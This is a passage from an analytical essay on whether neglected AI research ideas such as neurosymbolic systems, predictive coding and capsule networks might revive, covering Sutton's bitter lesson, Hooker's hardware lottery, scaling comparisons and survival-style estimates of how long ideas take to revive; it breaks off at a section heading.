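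Fermat's Last Theorem was proved in the 1990s, but its first computer-checked proof came in August, when dozens of Claude agents wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that the first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project. The same models succeeded once they had a platform that kept a map of which theorems depended on which. This map is a simple symbolic structure, and it made the difference between failure and success. Kevin Buzzard, who leads a human effort to formalise the theorem, checked the code for tricks and found none. He thinks the result adds nothing to mathematics but shows that AI can now formalise thousands of pages of literature.

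### Who was right?

In July 2025, Marcus argued in *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* that recent models had proved neurosymbolic AI right, after what he saw as decades of industry efforts to suppress the idea. His evidence was that leading models did better when they could run code in Python, a symbolic system. xAI, for example, reported that Grok 4 scored about 25% on a hard general exam without tools and about 39% with them. Those tools included web search, so not all of the gain came from running code.

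Critics thought this set too low a bar for neurosymbolic AI. In a Hacker News discussion titled *o3 and Grok 4 accidentally vindicate neurosymbolic AI*, one commenter called the post a surrender and said that if a Python interpreter counts, the big AI companies had been winning for Marcus's side since 2022. On this view, the reasoning is learned and the interpreter is ordinary software that any programmer might use. Another commenter replied that Marcus was complaining about leaders in the field who had dismissed any need for symbols.

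Kautz agrees with Marcus. The University of Virginia's *Neurosymbolic Reasoning* page describes Kautz's research topic as giving LLMs the ability to use formal reasoning tools, and lists his 2025 paper "Tools Are All You Need". But Artur d'Avila Garcez, another leading advocate, wrote in December 2025 that industry leaders had not adopted the neurosymbolic approach. *Neurosymbolic AI* (d'Avila Garcez, 2025) describes the approach as smaller models that reuse symbolic knowledge, which a Python interpreter does not provide. Two supporters of the same idea reached opposite conclusions about the same industry within six months because they meant different designs.

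One way to tell the designs apart is to take away each half and see what remains.

| System | Without the network | Without the symbolic part |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGeometry | 14 of 30 problems | Suggestions for extra points, but no proofs |
| DeepProbLog | Addition, but no way to read the images | 93.5% instead of 97.2% |
| OpenAI's Unique Games proof | Nothing | The argument, without the certainty |
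| A coding agent | Nothing | Programs that nobody has run |

A coding agent works in a loop that Szeider outlines for tools in general. The developer describes the available tools to the LLM. When the LLM outputs a request in the agreed format, ordinary software runs the tool and adds the result to the context, and the LLM continues. Suppose the agent must fix a program that gives wrong dates. The LLM reads the code, proposes leap years as a possible cause, writes a test for 29 February and outputs a request to run it. The interpreter binds the variables, follows the rules exactly and returns an error. The LLM reads the error and changes a line of the code.

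This is Neuro[Symbolic] in Kautz's scheme, so the prediction that AI would need to call exact symbolic software was right. It deserves some credit, because many people expected larger networks to make such tools unnecessary. But the choice of what to test, the guess about leap years and the repair all came from learned weights, contrary to predictions that networks could not do that part. Marcus's 2020 paper "The Next Decade in AI" also called for large stores of explicit knowledge and built-in models of the world, whereas LLMs have mostly picked up what they know from text.

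### The tightly integrated designs

The designs that put logic into the network have scaled least. DeepProbLog's addition test shows one reason. There are at most ten ways for two digits to make a given sum, but 10,000 ways for two four-digit numbers to add up to 9,999. In later comparisons, DeepProbLog handled two-digit numbers but ran out of time on four-digit ones. Newer methods handle 15-digit numbers by approximating the logic with another network, which loses some of the exactness that was the reason for using logic.

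Logic Tensor Networks avoid listing the possibilities by treating truth as a number between 0 and 1, but training can then partly satisfy a rule by making its condition less true. A common formula for the truth of "if A then B" is 1 − A + A × B. If the rule is that every cat is an animal, and the network rates a picture 0.9 for "cat" and 0.4 for "animal", the rule's truth is 1 − 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.46. The gradient increases this value both by raising the "animal" rating, as intended, and by lowering the "cat" rating, even if the picture does show a cat.

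A network can also satisfy the logical rules while learning the wrong concepts. If every training pair in the addition test contained one 0 and one 1, a network that read each 0 as a 1 and each 1 as a 0 would still get every sum right. Researchers call this a reasoning shortcut, and a perfect score on the training task would not reveal it.

Marcus's *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* describes a recent hybrid by Timothy Duggan and colleagues that used nearly a hundred times less energy than the purely neural system it was compared with. Marcus adds that the hybrid was built for one purpose, and that the field still lacks a general system that can work out which rules a task needs. DreamCoder was a small-scale attempt at such a system.

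IBM backs neurosymbolic methods as a path to AGI, but Scientific American reports that LeCun thinks they are "incompatible" with the way networks learn. His objection is strongest for logic inside the network, because discrete symbols, like spikes, have no useful gradient. It hardly applies to external tools, which need no gradient. In the same article, Sutton called adding a hand-made symbolic element "probably a mistake", arguing that built-in human knowledge tends to perform worse than methods that rely on computation.

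Mainstream AI already used tools such as calculators, and during 2026 the leading laboratories began routinely using proof checkers in their mathematics work. Guided search like AlphaGeometry's works at the top level in a narrow field. Logic inside the network is still dormant. It has active supporters and reduces the data needed for small problems, but no leading system uses it.

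## The bitter lesson as an argument against waiting for neglected ideas

Sutton's objection to hand-made symbolic parts goes back to *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), a short essay about why AI methods succeed. People who expect larger versions of today's systems to reach AGI often cite it, and some conclude from it that nobody should wait for a neglected idea. Sutton's own argument is narrower, and he now uses it to support continual learning, one of the eight families.

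### The argument and its cases

Sutton bases the lesson on 70 years of AI research. It has three steps:

1. The cost of computation falls exponentially. Researchers tend to plan as if they will always have today's amount, and then the main way to do better is to build in what people know about the problem.
2. Over slightly longer than a typical project, far more computation becomes available. General methods that can use it overtake those with built-in knowledge. Sutton names two such methods, search and learning.
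3. Work on built-in knowledge therefore helps at first but is largely wasted in the long run. Its gains level off, and the added complexity makes it harder to use more computation.

| Field | Built-in knowledge | What overtook it |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Human understanding of the game's structure | Deep search on special hardware, which beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 |
| Go | Human knowledge, used to avoid searching | Search combined with learning from self-play, about 20 years later |
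| Speech recognition | Facts about words, speech sounds and the vocal tract | Statistical models from the 1970s on, then deep learning |
| Computer vision | Hand-designed detectors for edges and other features | Deep networks that learn their own features |

Sutton picked these cases, and each is a task where it is easy to tell which method won. He leaves out general methods that received more computation and still fell short. The cases are good evidence that built-in knowledge often loses, but weaker evidence that any particular general method will win.

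He also warns researchers against looking for "simple ways to think about space, objects, multiple agents, or symmetries". He argues that the world is too complicated to describe by hand, so they should build in methods that can discover such things.

### From "computation wins" to "don't wait"

Amodei goes further, arguing that clever techniques and calls for a new method matter very little. In the February 2026 interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he told Patel he had held essentially the same view since 2017, when he wrote a document titled "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". He thinks only about seven things matter: the amount of computation, the quantity of data, its quality and breadth, the length of training, an objective that keeps working at any scale, and two that concern numerical stability.

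Sutton's premises do not imply that nobody should wait for neglected ideas. He compares general methods with methods that build in human knowledge, and an old or unpopular idea can be either. Many researchers neglected neural networks through much of the 1990s and 2000s, yet Sutton counts their success in speech and vision as part of the lesson. The argument against waiting also assumes that LLMs are general enough to reach AGI and that more computation will supply whatever they now lack, and the history of chess can't establish either assumption.

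Amodei's list also leaves room for new ideas, because someone has to invent an objective that scales. A JEPA would replace the objective used in today's systems. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, expects new ideas to matter more soon. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), he calls 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and expects another age of research from 2026. Amodei's company sells LLMs and Sutskever's has raised $3 billion for research, so both have a financial interest in this debate.

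The lesson does support the more modest advice that a laboratory shouldn't stop scaling while it waits for a better idea, because its existing general methods will probably make good use of the extra computation. But this gives other researchers no reason to stop looking for better ideas.

### Applying the lesson to the eight families

| Family | Knowledge of the world that people build in | What Sutton's argument implies |
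|---|---|---|
| Capsule networks | Poses, and a hierarchy of parts and wholes | Against |
| Neurosymbolic systems | Hand-written rules in some designs, little in others | Against hand-written rules, but not against searching for proofs or programs |
| Joint-embedding predictive architectures | Little in the objective, more in LeCun's full agent, with its fixed drives | For the objective, partly against the agent |
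| Continual learning | None | For |
| Neuroevolution | None | For |
| Predictive coding | None | Undecided |
| Hebbian and other local rules | None | Undecided |
| Spiking networks | None | Undecided |

The bitter lesson clearly counts against capsules and hand-written rules. Hand-written rules helped AlphaGeometry in 2024, but a year later general LLMs reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad without them. AXIOM, an active-inference agent, shows how built-in knowledge can help early on. Its assumptions about objects and motion put it ahead of its rivals after 10,000 steps of practice, though the rivals improved with more practice.

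Predictive coding, local learning rules and spiking neurons copy features of the brain but contain no facts about the world, so Sutton's warning against building in human knowledge does not apply to them directly. The bitter lesson does not settle how well each would improve with more computation.

Neuroevolution shows that generality alone does not make a method efficient. It makes fewer assumptions about a problem than most methods, yet to train a small language model, evolution strategies used about 180 times as many GPU-hours as gradient descent, which is also a general method.

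### Does Sutton think LLMs fit the lesson?

In September 2025 Patel published an interview with Sutton, *Richard Sutton*, under the heading "LLMs aren't Bitter-Lesson-pilled". Sutton was more hedged, calling it an "interesting question" whether LLMs are a case of the lesson. They use massive computation, but they also build in a great deal of human knowledge through text. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. If that happens, LLMs will be another example of a method that relied on human knowledge and was surpassed by a more general one.

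Patel objected that a laboratory could start with an LLM and then let it learn from experience. Sutton agreed that this is possible in principle, but said that starting from human knowledge has always turned out badly in practice because researchers become attached to it. His best precedent is AlphaZero, which improved on the Go program AlphaGo by dropping human knowledge and learning only from its own games. But self-play suits games better than work like Patel's court case, where human text may be more useful.

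Sutton made two other points that weaken the case against waiting. He said that gradient descent only finds solutions to the problems used in training, and that networks generalise well because researchers keep adjusting them until they do. If so, a general method for producing good generalisation is still missing, and more computation alone will not provide it. He also described the lesson as an "empirical observation about a particular period in history" that need not hold for the next 70 years. He is pursuing continual learning through Oak Lab.

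### Convolution, attention and Brooks's reply

The roboticist Rodney Brooks answered Sutton within days in *A Better Lesson*. He pointed out that convolutional networks, deep learning's most celebrated success at the time, depend on a human design. If a layer turns one 32 × 32 grid of numbers into another, and every output has its own weight for every input, the layer needs about a million weights. A 3 × 3 convolution uses the same nine weights everywhere, because its designers assumed that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. Brooks thought that making a network learn this from data would take many times more computation.

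Sutton had already allowed for this, writing in his essay that modern vision networks keep convolution and "certain kinds of invariances". This is in some tension with his warning about symmetries. Later results partly supported him, because vision transformers drop most of these built-in assumptions and caught up with convolutional networks once they had very large training sets. But people also designed attention, deciding that every token should be able to draw on any earlier one and that the same weights should serve every position.

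The built-in structure that has lasted makes weak assumptions that are nearly always true. Capsule routing made a much stronger assumption, that each part belongs to one whole. A commenter on Brooks's post described the aim as building in knowledge that rules out wrong solutions without ruling out right ones. The bitter lesson therefore applies less to weak assumptions than to strong ones, and a dormant idea that adds a weak, widely valid assumption could still succeed.

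Brooks also argued that learning from data often just moves the human work elsewhere. He cited a network for self-driving cars that misclassified a stop sign with tape on it as a 45 mph speed limit sign. People know that stop signs are red. In Brooks's view, collecting and labelling enough images to teach a network this is another way of building knowledge in. Sutton has a similar doubt about LLMs because their knowledge also comes from people.

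He also objected that people can learn from a handful of examples, while networks need billions. Amodei accepts that this is a "genuine puzzle" but guesses that it doesn't matter. He thinks of training as something between evolution and a lifetime of learning, in which case it shouldn't be compared with one person's experience alone. That could explain why training needs so much data, but it doesn't show that no better method exists.

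### Which ideas suit the available chips

Sara Hooker, then at Google, offered another reason why the best idea may not win. Her paper *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) is named for cases where an idea succeeds because it suits the available chips and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives.

Her main example is deep learning. By 1989 researchers had both backpropagation and convolutional networks, but ordinary processors worked through instructions one at a time and had a single narrow channel to memory, so training many layers was impractical. Most of the specialised machines of the period suited LISP and Prolog, programming languages designed for logic, so they helped symbolic AI. Graphics processors, built for video games, turned out to be good at multiplying matrices. In 2012 Google researchers used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats, and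 a year later another team did the same task with two cores and four graphics processors.

This complicates Sutton's first two steps. He treats computation as a resource any general method can use, but the computation that became cheap was mostly matrix multiplication. Chips now favour transformers in particular, and *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that this could hold back alternatives such as text diffusion, which repeatedly refines a whole passage.

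Spiking networks and analog versions of predictive coding have the strongest case for having lost the "hardware lottery", meaning that they were held back because they didn't suit the available hardware. Hooker estimated in 2020 that a new chip takes $30–80 million and two to three years to develop, and chip makers want a use that will last more than three years. Researchers therefore have trouble getting a chip made for an unproven idea, which makes it harder to show that the idea works.

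*First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) replies that researchers can shape hardware too, by writing algorithms for planned chips, which helps create a market for them. Money is also less of an obstacle than it was. Hooker's upper figure for the cost of designing a chip is about 8% of what AMI Labs raised in March 2026, although the most advanced chips cost more.

Hardware also explains slow training better than it explains poor results. Small capsule networks, and the spiking networks that Yan and colleagues modelled on a neuromorphic chip, disappointed even where hardware was no obstacle. Slow hardware can reduce accuracy indirectly, because researchers run fewer experiments and tune the method less. Hooker admits it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware, so the hardware lottery is difficult to rule out as a reason for any idea's failure.

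### Do better algorithms need large computers?

Brooks also objected that Moore's law was slowing, and recent estimates partly support him. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) cites an estimate that a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much AI computation each year, which halves the cost roughly every 2.6 years. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the computation used to train notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year. Most of that growth must therefore have come from bigger budgets. Sutton's premise still holds, but at this rate cheaper chips alone would take about ten years to increase computation 14-fold.

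A 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that better algorithms also cut the computation needed to train a language model to a given standard by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues found little of this gain in small models. An LSTM, the recurrent design that transformers replaced, needed only 7.9 times as much computation as a small transformer with the period's main improvements.

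They then trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes, up to 29 million weights. The 7.9-fold gap was for an easy target. For a harder one, the LSTM needed 29 times as much computation as the transformer. This kind of advantage compounds. Suppose halving the error takes one design 1,000 times more computation and another 2,000 times more. If both start with the same error and the same amount of computation, the first needs half as much computation as the second after one halving and a quarter as much after two.

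Extended to 2023 training budgets, the trend gives a total gain of about 3,360-fold. The switch to transformers (352-fold) and a better balance between model size and training data (3.7-fold) account for 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale. This is a long extrapolation, since a 2023 budget was about a million times larger than that of the smallest runs used to fit the trend. Researchers have also tuned LSTMs far less than transformers at large sizes.

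The result still gives supporters of dormant ideas their best argument, because an idea that looks mediocre in a small test could be much better in a large one. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, found a hint of this with two methods meant to reduce the computing resources attention needs. In a model of about 50 million weights, sparse attention made training about half as efficient as the baseline, and multi-query attention about two-thirds as efficient. At 110 million weights, both were nearly as efficient as the baseline. However, both runs stopped well before training had converged. The published figures also conflict, since both methods reached a lower final error than the baseline at the larger size, which should mean they were more efficient. Sanderson and colleagues advise researchers not to dismiss an idea on small-scale results alone if they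 have reason to think its benefits depend on scale.

Barnett's study suggests that finding good ideas often doesn't require large computers. He listed 36 innovations used to train two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers limited to the computation that trained GPT-2, or to eight Nvidia H100 chips, could have developed about half of them. The original transformer experiments ran on one machine with eight graphics processors, and Sanderson and colleagues estimate that the transformer was already 20 to 50 times as efficient as its rivals at that scale. So an idea whose advantage grows with scale can show that advantage at modest scale.

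Barnett counted only published experiments, leaving out failed attempts and much of the later testing of whether an idea still works in larger models. His list also contains only ideas used in leading models, so it could not include an idea that helps only at scales larger than anyone has tried.

### The test that dormant ideas still need

Sutton's argument implies that a dormant idea that has never been tried with much computation should see its early gains level off if people have built knowledge of the world into it. If the idea is a form of search or learning, it could overtake the mainstream method despite a low score on a small task, but only if it gains more from each increase in computation.

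Researchers could test this by training the idea and its mainstream rival at a range of sizes, tuning both equally well at each size, and seeing whether the gap narrows. The test does not require a leading laboratory. The 2023 training budget that Gundlach and colleagues used, 1.3 × 10²² operations, would take eight H100 chips nearly seven weeks at 40% of their top speed. Tuning would multiply the computation, as would the extra steps that methods such as predictive coding need.

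Nobody appears to have run the full test on any of the eight families, and Gundlach and colleagues included none of them. Wu, Liu and Chen came closest by testing local learning rules in small transformers, but the rules fell further behind backpropagation as the models grew. Predictive coding has reached only ten layers on ImageNet. The largest spiking language models and V-JEPA 2 used far more computation, but their developers did not compare them with mainstream alternatives trained with the same amount of computation. Nobody has run such a test on continual learning, which Sutton favours, at the size of an LLM.

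## How often old ideas revive, and after how long

When a dormant idea has not had a full scaling test, its supporters usually appeal to history, because researchers once neglected the methods behind today's systems too. Seppo Linnainmaa described efficient backpropagation in a 1970 master's thesis that did not mention neural networks, according to *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014). Hooker dates the method earlier, to 1963. Schmidhuber (2013), in *My First Deep Learning System of 1991 + Deep Learning Timeline 1962-2013*, dates convolutional layers to Kunihiko Fukushima's work of 1979, and their first training by backpropagation to a 1989 paper by LeCun and colleagues. A convolutional network trained by backpropagation won the ImageNet competition in 2012, 42 years after Linnainmaa's thesis and 33 years after Fukushima's network. The LSTM took only 12 years, from its introduction in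 1997 to its wins in three handwriting-recognition contests in 2009.

### Six breakthroughs and their lags

The best-known attempt to measure this pattern is *Datasets Over Algorithms*, a 2016 essay by Alexander Wissner-Gross published by Edge. It gives the ages of the main algorithm and the main dataset behind each of six famous advances.

| Advance | Year | Algorithm | Algorithm's age (years) | Dataset's age (years) |
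|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-level speech recognition | 1994 | Hidden Markov model | 10 | 3 |
| Deep Blue beats Garry Kasparov at chess | 1997 | NegaScout search | 14 | 6 |
| Google's Arabic and Chinese translation | 2005 | Statistical machine translation | 17 | 0 |
| IBM's Watson wins the quiz show *Jeopardy!* | 2011 | Mixture of experts | 20 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet nears human accuracy at recognising objects | 2014 | Convolutional network | 25 | 4 |
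| DeepMind's system matches people on 29 Atari games | 2015 | Q-learning | 23 | 2 |
| Average | | | 18.2 | 2.7 |

The algorithm lags add up to 109 years and the dataset lags to 16, which gives the essay's averages of "about eighteen years" and "less than three". The ratio of the two averages is 6.8, a little more than the essay's "about six".

Wissner-Gross concluded that data may have been the limiting factor, and that the algorithms for the next advances might already exist. He suggested that machines might pass standardised exams within a few years if they had the right training data. LLMs were passing many such exams by 2023, but they used the transformer, which appeared a year after his essay.

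The lags are also weaker evidence about AI in general than they seem. All six algorithms date from 1983 to 1992, so later advances were bound to have longer lags, which is why the lags rise almost steadily down the table. Newer ideas have sometimes succeeded much faster. The transformer appeared in 2017 and the first GPT model in 2018, and adding that one-year lag to the six would reduce the average to 15.7.

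The dataset lags are short partly because teams collect data once they have a method that can use it. Google, for example, gathered its 1.8 trillion words and word fragments in the same year as its advance in translation. In chess, data probably wasn't the constraint, since Deep Blue won mainly through fast search on special chips.

### Were the new ideas really new data?

In 2025 the AI researcher Jack Morris made a similar argument about LLMs, in an essay that Freethink reprinted as *There are no new ideas in AI — only new datasets*. He lists four breakthroughs, traces their learning methods to the 1990s or earlier, and ties each breakthrough to a new source of data.

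| Breakthrough | Older method | Data it made usable |
|---|---|---|
| Deep networks (2012) | Learning from labelled examples, with a loss that goes back to Claude Shannon's work in the 1940s | ImageNet's labelled photographs |
| Transformers and LLMs (2017–18) | The same | Text from the web |
| Training on human feedback (2022) | Reinforcement learning with policy gradients (1992) | People's judgements of answers |
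| Reasoning models (2024) | The same | Automatic checkers, such as calculators and compilers |

Morris expects the next breakthrough to be an old idea that resurfaces together with a new source of data, perhaps video or robots. But he thinks the choice of method matters little. His main evidence is that some researchers spent about a year adjusting a state-space model, an alternative to the transformer, until it did about as well as a transformer trained on the same data. He infers that a dataset limits what any method can learn from it.

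One tie is limited evidence for such a broad conclusion. Gundlach and colleagues' comparison of LSTMs and transformers suggests that a different method could have required far more computation to learn from the same data. Some of the "new" data also came from older sources. Compilers date from the 1950s and the web from the early 1990s, but laboratories began training models with them at scale only when they had both a suitable method and enough computation.

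MNIST provides a cleaner test because its images had stayed the same since the 1990s. In 2010, ordinary backpropagation set a new record on them, with an error rate of 0.35%. Schmidhuber, whose laboratory set the record, mainly credits a fast program for graphics processors. The missing ingredient was therefore sometimes data and sometimes computation.

### Adding the ideas that are still waiting

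Both lists contain only ideas that succeeded. An average lag of 18 years therefore describes how long those ideas took, but it can't be used to estimate the probability that another idea will succeed.

A broader sample that includes disappointing cases can look quite different from a list of breakthroughs. *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve* (2021) surveyed whole families of algorithms for problems with exact solutions, such as finding the shortest route between two points. It found that 14% of the families had improved enough to transform how people could use them, while others had barely improved. The survey measured improvement, not revival.

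The eight families in this report can supply some of those missing cases. Their starting dates require some judgement.

| Family | Starting point | Age in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hebbian and other local rules | Hebb's book, 1949 | 77 |
| Continual learning | McCloskey and Cohen's demonstration of forgetting, 1989 | 37 |
| Neuroevolution | Training a network with a genetic algorithm, 1989 | 37 |
| Joint embedding | Siamese networks, 1993 | 33 |
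| Neurosymbolic systems | Early systems that combined rules with learning, 1994 | 32 |
| Spiking networks | Wolfgang Maass's analysis of their computing power, 1997 | 29 |
| Predictive coding | Rao and Ballard's model, 1999 | 27 |
| Capsule networks | Transforming auto-encoders, 2011 | 15 |

The date for neuroevolution comes from a paper by David Montana and Lawrence Davis, listed in *Neuroevolution in Deep Neural Networks* (2020). The idea of neurosymbolic systems could be much older. *Neural-Symbolic Learning and Reasoning* (2017) traces it to 1943, when Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts showed that simple threshold units can compute logic, but says the idea was "largely dormant until the 1990s".

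None of the eight counts as revived in the basic calculation, so each is still waiting. Medical researchers have the same problem when a trial ends with some patients still alive. The Kaplan–Meier method handles this by following every case from its start. Each time a case revives, the method multiplies the share still waiting by the fraction of the remaining cases that did not revive. A case that has not revived stays in the count up to its present age and then drops out, without being treated as either revived or permanently dormant.

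The count starts with 14 cases. One revives after 10 years, leaving 13 of the 14, or 93%, still dormant. Capsule networks drop out of the count at 15 years, and 11 cases remain when the next one revives at 17.

| Years since publication | Cases still in the count | Share still waiting | Share revived |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14 | 93% | 7% |
| 14 | 13 | 86% | 14% |
| 17 | 11 | 78% | 22% |
| 20 | 10 | 70% | 30% |
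| 23 | 9 | 62% | 38% |
| 25 | 8 | 55% | 45% |

On this estimate, about 45% of ideas revive within 25 years. The other seven families are all older than that and have not revived, so the share revived never reaches half and the median lag is undefined. Averaging only the families that revived gives a lag of 18 years, which is much more optimistic.

The 45% mostly reflects how the 14 cases were chosen, so it is not a real success rate. Six of the 14 are successes, which is 43%, and the method raises this to 45% because capsule networks are young. Wissner-Gross chose the six because they had succeeded, and the eight families are in this report because they have not. The sample also leaves out ideas that everyone has abandoned.

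The next table shows how much the result depends on such choices. Each row makes one change to the basic calculation.

| Change | Revived within 25 years | Half revived by |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | Never |
| Count neurosymbolic systems as revived in 2026, through code tools and proof checkers | 45% | 32 years |
| Count neuroevolution as revived in 2025, through AlphaEvolve | 45% | 36 years |
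| Count both | 45% | 32 years |
| Count joint embedding as revived in 2020, through contrastive learning | 45% | 27 years |
| Date convolutional networks from 1979 instead of 1989 | 38% | 35 years |
| Date predictive coding from 2017, when it became a way to train networks on labelled examples | 49% | Never |
| Add 14 abandoned ideas, all more than 25 years old | 22% | Never |

Counting more families as revived does not change the 25-year figure, because the added families all took longer than 25 years to revive, but it does make it possible to calculate a median. Of the three, joint embedding has the strongest case for being counted as revived, since standard vision encoders already use it. The case for neuroevolution is weaker, since AlphaEvolve evolves programs rather than neural networks.

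Long waits can also distort the estimate. If neurosymbolic systems date from 1943 and revived in 2026, the method implies that every idea revives within 83 years, because no idea in the sample is still dormant after a longer wait.

Even if the 14 cases were a random sample, the 95% interval for the 25-year figure would run from roughly 20% to 75%. The two groups are also held to different standards, since Wissner-Gross counted a single landmark achievement as success, whereas a dormant family has to become a standard part of leading systems. The estimate is therefore useful for showing the direction of the bias in a list of successes, but not for predicting whether any one idea will revive.

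### Sleeping beauties

Researchers who study citations have much larger samples. They call a paper a "sleeping beauty" if it is ignored for years and then suddenly cited. In *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015) examined 22 million papers from more than a century of research. They draw a straight line from a paper's citations in its first year to its citations in its best year. For each year in between, they divide the shortfall of its actual citations from the line by that year's citations, or by 1 if there were none. The sum is the paper's "beauty coefficient". A paper with no citations for five years and ten in the next scores 20, while one with the same burst after ten years without citations scores 45.

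The 15 papers with the highest scores were dormant for 46 to 101 years, with a median of 67. One of them, Karl Pearson's 1901 paper on principal components (the directions that Oja's rule finds), was dormant until 2002. Ke and colleagues call delayed recognition "not exceptional", meaning that scores form a continuous range with no clear line between sleeping beauties and ordinary papers. But they also found that the vast majority of papers have low scores.

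Studies that define delayed recognition by fixed citation thresholds find very few cases. *The Myth of Delayed Recognition* (Glänzel and Garfield, 2004) followed 450,000 articles from 1980 and found only 60, or one in 7,500, that had few citations for five years and then became highly cited. *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* (van Raan, 2015) looked at papers that averaged at most one citation a year for their first ten years. In engineering and computer science, 367 of about 1.16 million, or roughly one in 3,100, then averaged at least five a year over the next ten years. In physics, the figure was one in 2,700.

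Some of these awakenings may be due to chance. Burrell (2005) argues in *Are "sleeping beauties" to be expected?* that a random citation process could produce them, and *A mathematical theory of citing* produced a sleeping beauty in a simulation of scientists who choose their references at random. Chance does not easily explain the extreme cases. When Ke and colleagues shuffled the citations among physics papers, the highest score was 30, while one 1951 paper scored 1,722 in the actual data.

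These rates do not transfer directly to neural networks, because a sleeping beauty is a paper that few people read, while the dormant ideas are famous. Sabour and colleagues' capsule paper, for example, led to a lot of follow-up research within a few years. Capsules are held back by their performance, not by neglect. A more relevant earlier finding of van Raan's is that the chance of waking falls quickly with time for papers that nobody cites, but depends much less on time for papers that keep a few readers. If something similar holds for research programmes, an idea's age matters less when it still has active supporters, as all eight families do.

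The studies also suggest that revivals often come from other fields. Among Ke and colleagues' 1,000 most extreme sleeping beauties, about 80% received at least three-quarters of their citations from other fields. For example, a 1977 paper by Wayne Zachary about a small social network went almost unnoticed for about 30 years, until researchers in the new field of network science adopted it as a standard test case. Graphics processors designed for video games similarly helped revive deep learning.

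### Why each family is dormant

*Delayed Recognition* lists proposed reasons why scientists overlook good papers, including too much to read, poor writing, weak promotion, conflict with existing theory and the author's low standing. Few of these apply here. Hinton, LeCun and Friston, for example, are among the best-known researchers in their fields. The eight families seem to have gone dormant for five technical reasons instead: a lack of data, a lack of computing power, unsuitable chips, no advantage over the rival method, and a false premise.

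| Family | Main cause | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive coding | No advantage on existing chips | In wide networks it computes nearly the same gradients as backpropagation in more steps |
| Hebbian and other local rules | No advantage | In small language models, the gap to backpropagation grew with size |
| Spiking networks | No advantage over ordinary networks with rounded numbers | The energy saving mostly disappears once estimates include memory and communication |
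| Capsule networks | False premise | The hierarchy of parts and wholes does not form |
| Joint embedding | Missing data and computation | It became standard for images once both were available, and is now being tried on video |
| Continual learning | Missing computation | Researchers judged systematic tests at the size of an LLM too expensive |
| Neuroevolution | No advantage where backpropagation works | It competes mainly where a score is available but an exact gradient is not |
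| Neurosymbolic systems | Missing data and computation for tool use, no advantage for logic inside the network | Proof checkers became useful at scale once LLMs could write formal code |

Predictive coding is the hardest to classify, because its supporters blame its slowness on the chips it runs on. *Faster Predictive Coding Networks via Better Initialization* (Pinchetti, Frieder and colleagues, 2026) compares methods by the number of matrix multiplications that must run in sequence. For a ten-layer network, backpropagation needs 19 per update, while predictive coding needs 100 with the usual number of settling steps and about 30 with the fewest steps that let the error reach the first layer.

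Their remedy is to start each image from the average settled activity of earlier images in the same class. This cut multiplications by up to fivefold, which brings the count close to backpropagation's. But the counts assume that every layer updates at once, which current software does not do efficiently. *Towards the Training of Deeper Predictive Coding Neural Networks* reports that predictive coding was slower than backpropagation on an Nvidia H100 chip, and that the difference grew with depth, mainly because its library could not update layers in parallel.

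Better chips and software would therefore remove a disadvantage for predictive coding but would not give it a clear lead. Innocenti writes that its proposed benefits, such as faster learning, "have not been consistently observed". A lack of suitable chips is an even weaker explanation for the limited success of spiking networks, which rarely saved energy even in Yan and colleagues' model of a neuromorphic chip.

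Capsule networks are the clearest case of a false premise. Mitterreiter and colleagues cite earlier studies that found that extra depth did not help and that routing did not improve accuracy. The best capsule network scored 60% on ImageNet, compared with about 91% for the best transformers at the time of the review.

According to *Towards Data-and Knowledge-Driven Artificial Intelligence* (2022), early neurosymbolic systems could not learn from large, noisy datasets because their designers built them for strict logic. LLMs provided that ability.

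### Which causes tend to go away

Ideas that stalled for lack of data or computation are the most likely to revive. Data and computation become more available for reasons unrelated to the idea, as happened with the web and with hardware built for video games, so supporters only need to keep the idea alive until there is enough. By this reasoning, joint embedding for video and continual learning have the best prospects of the eight ideas. Neurosymbolic tool use has already benefited from this growth.

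Unsuitable chips are a less reliable sign that an idea will revive, because someone has to build better ones. Hooker explains that the specialised neural-network chips of the 1980s and 1990s mostly failed because they had too few customers to pay for them. The wait can be very long. Charles Babbage designed a general-purpose computer in 1837, but the electronics to build one came only around the Second World War.

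An idea with no advantage over its rival gains little from more data or computation, since the rival gains too. It is more likely to revive in a niche that the rival can't fill, as evolution strategies may be doing in fine-tuning. An idea based on a false premise is the least likely to revive. Parts of it may return in a different form, as the competition between capsules did in slot attention, but the original design probably will not.

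These labels are easier to apply in hindsight. In 2000 a critic could reasonably have said that neural networks had no advantage over other techniques. Supporters of almost any failing idea can say that it needs more computation, and only a scaling test could check that claim. Removing one obstacle may also reveal another. Hooker compares successful ideas to the happy families in the first line of *Anna Karenina*, because an idea fails if any one of several conditions is missing.

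## The argument from missing ingredients to long timelines

People who doubt that AGI is near often combine the weaknesses of today's AI with the slow history of neural-network ideas. Their argument runs:

1. Current AI lacks an ingredient that general intelligence needs.
2. No candidate for that ingredient works at scale.
3. Ideas take decades to mature.
4. So AGI is far off.

LLM enthusiasts usually deny that anything essential is missing. But some researchers accept that something is missing and still think AGI could come soon, so the argument's other two premises need as much attention.

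### Is an ingredient missing?

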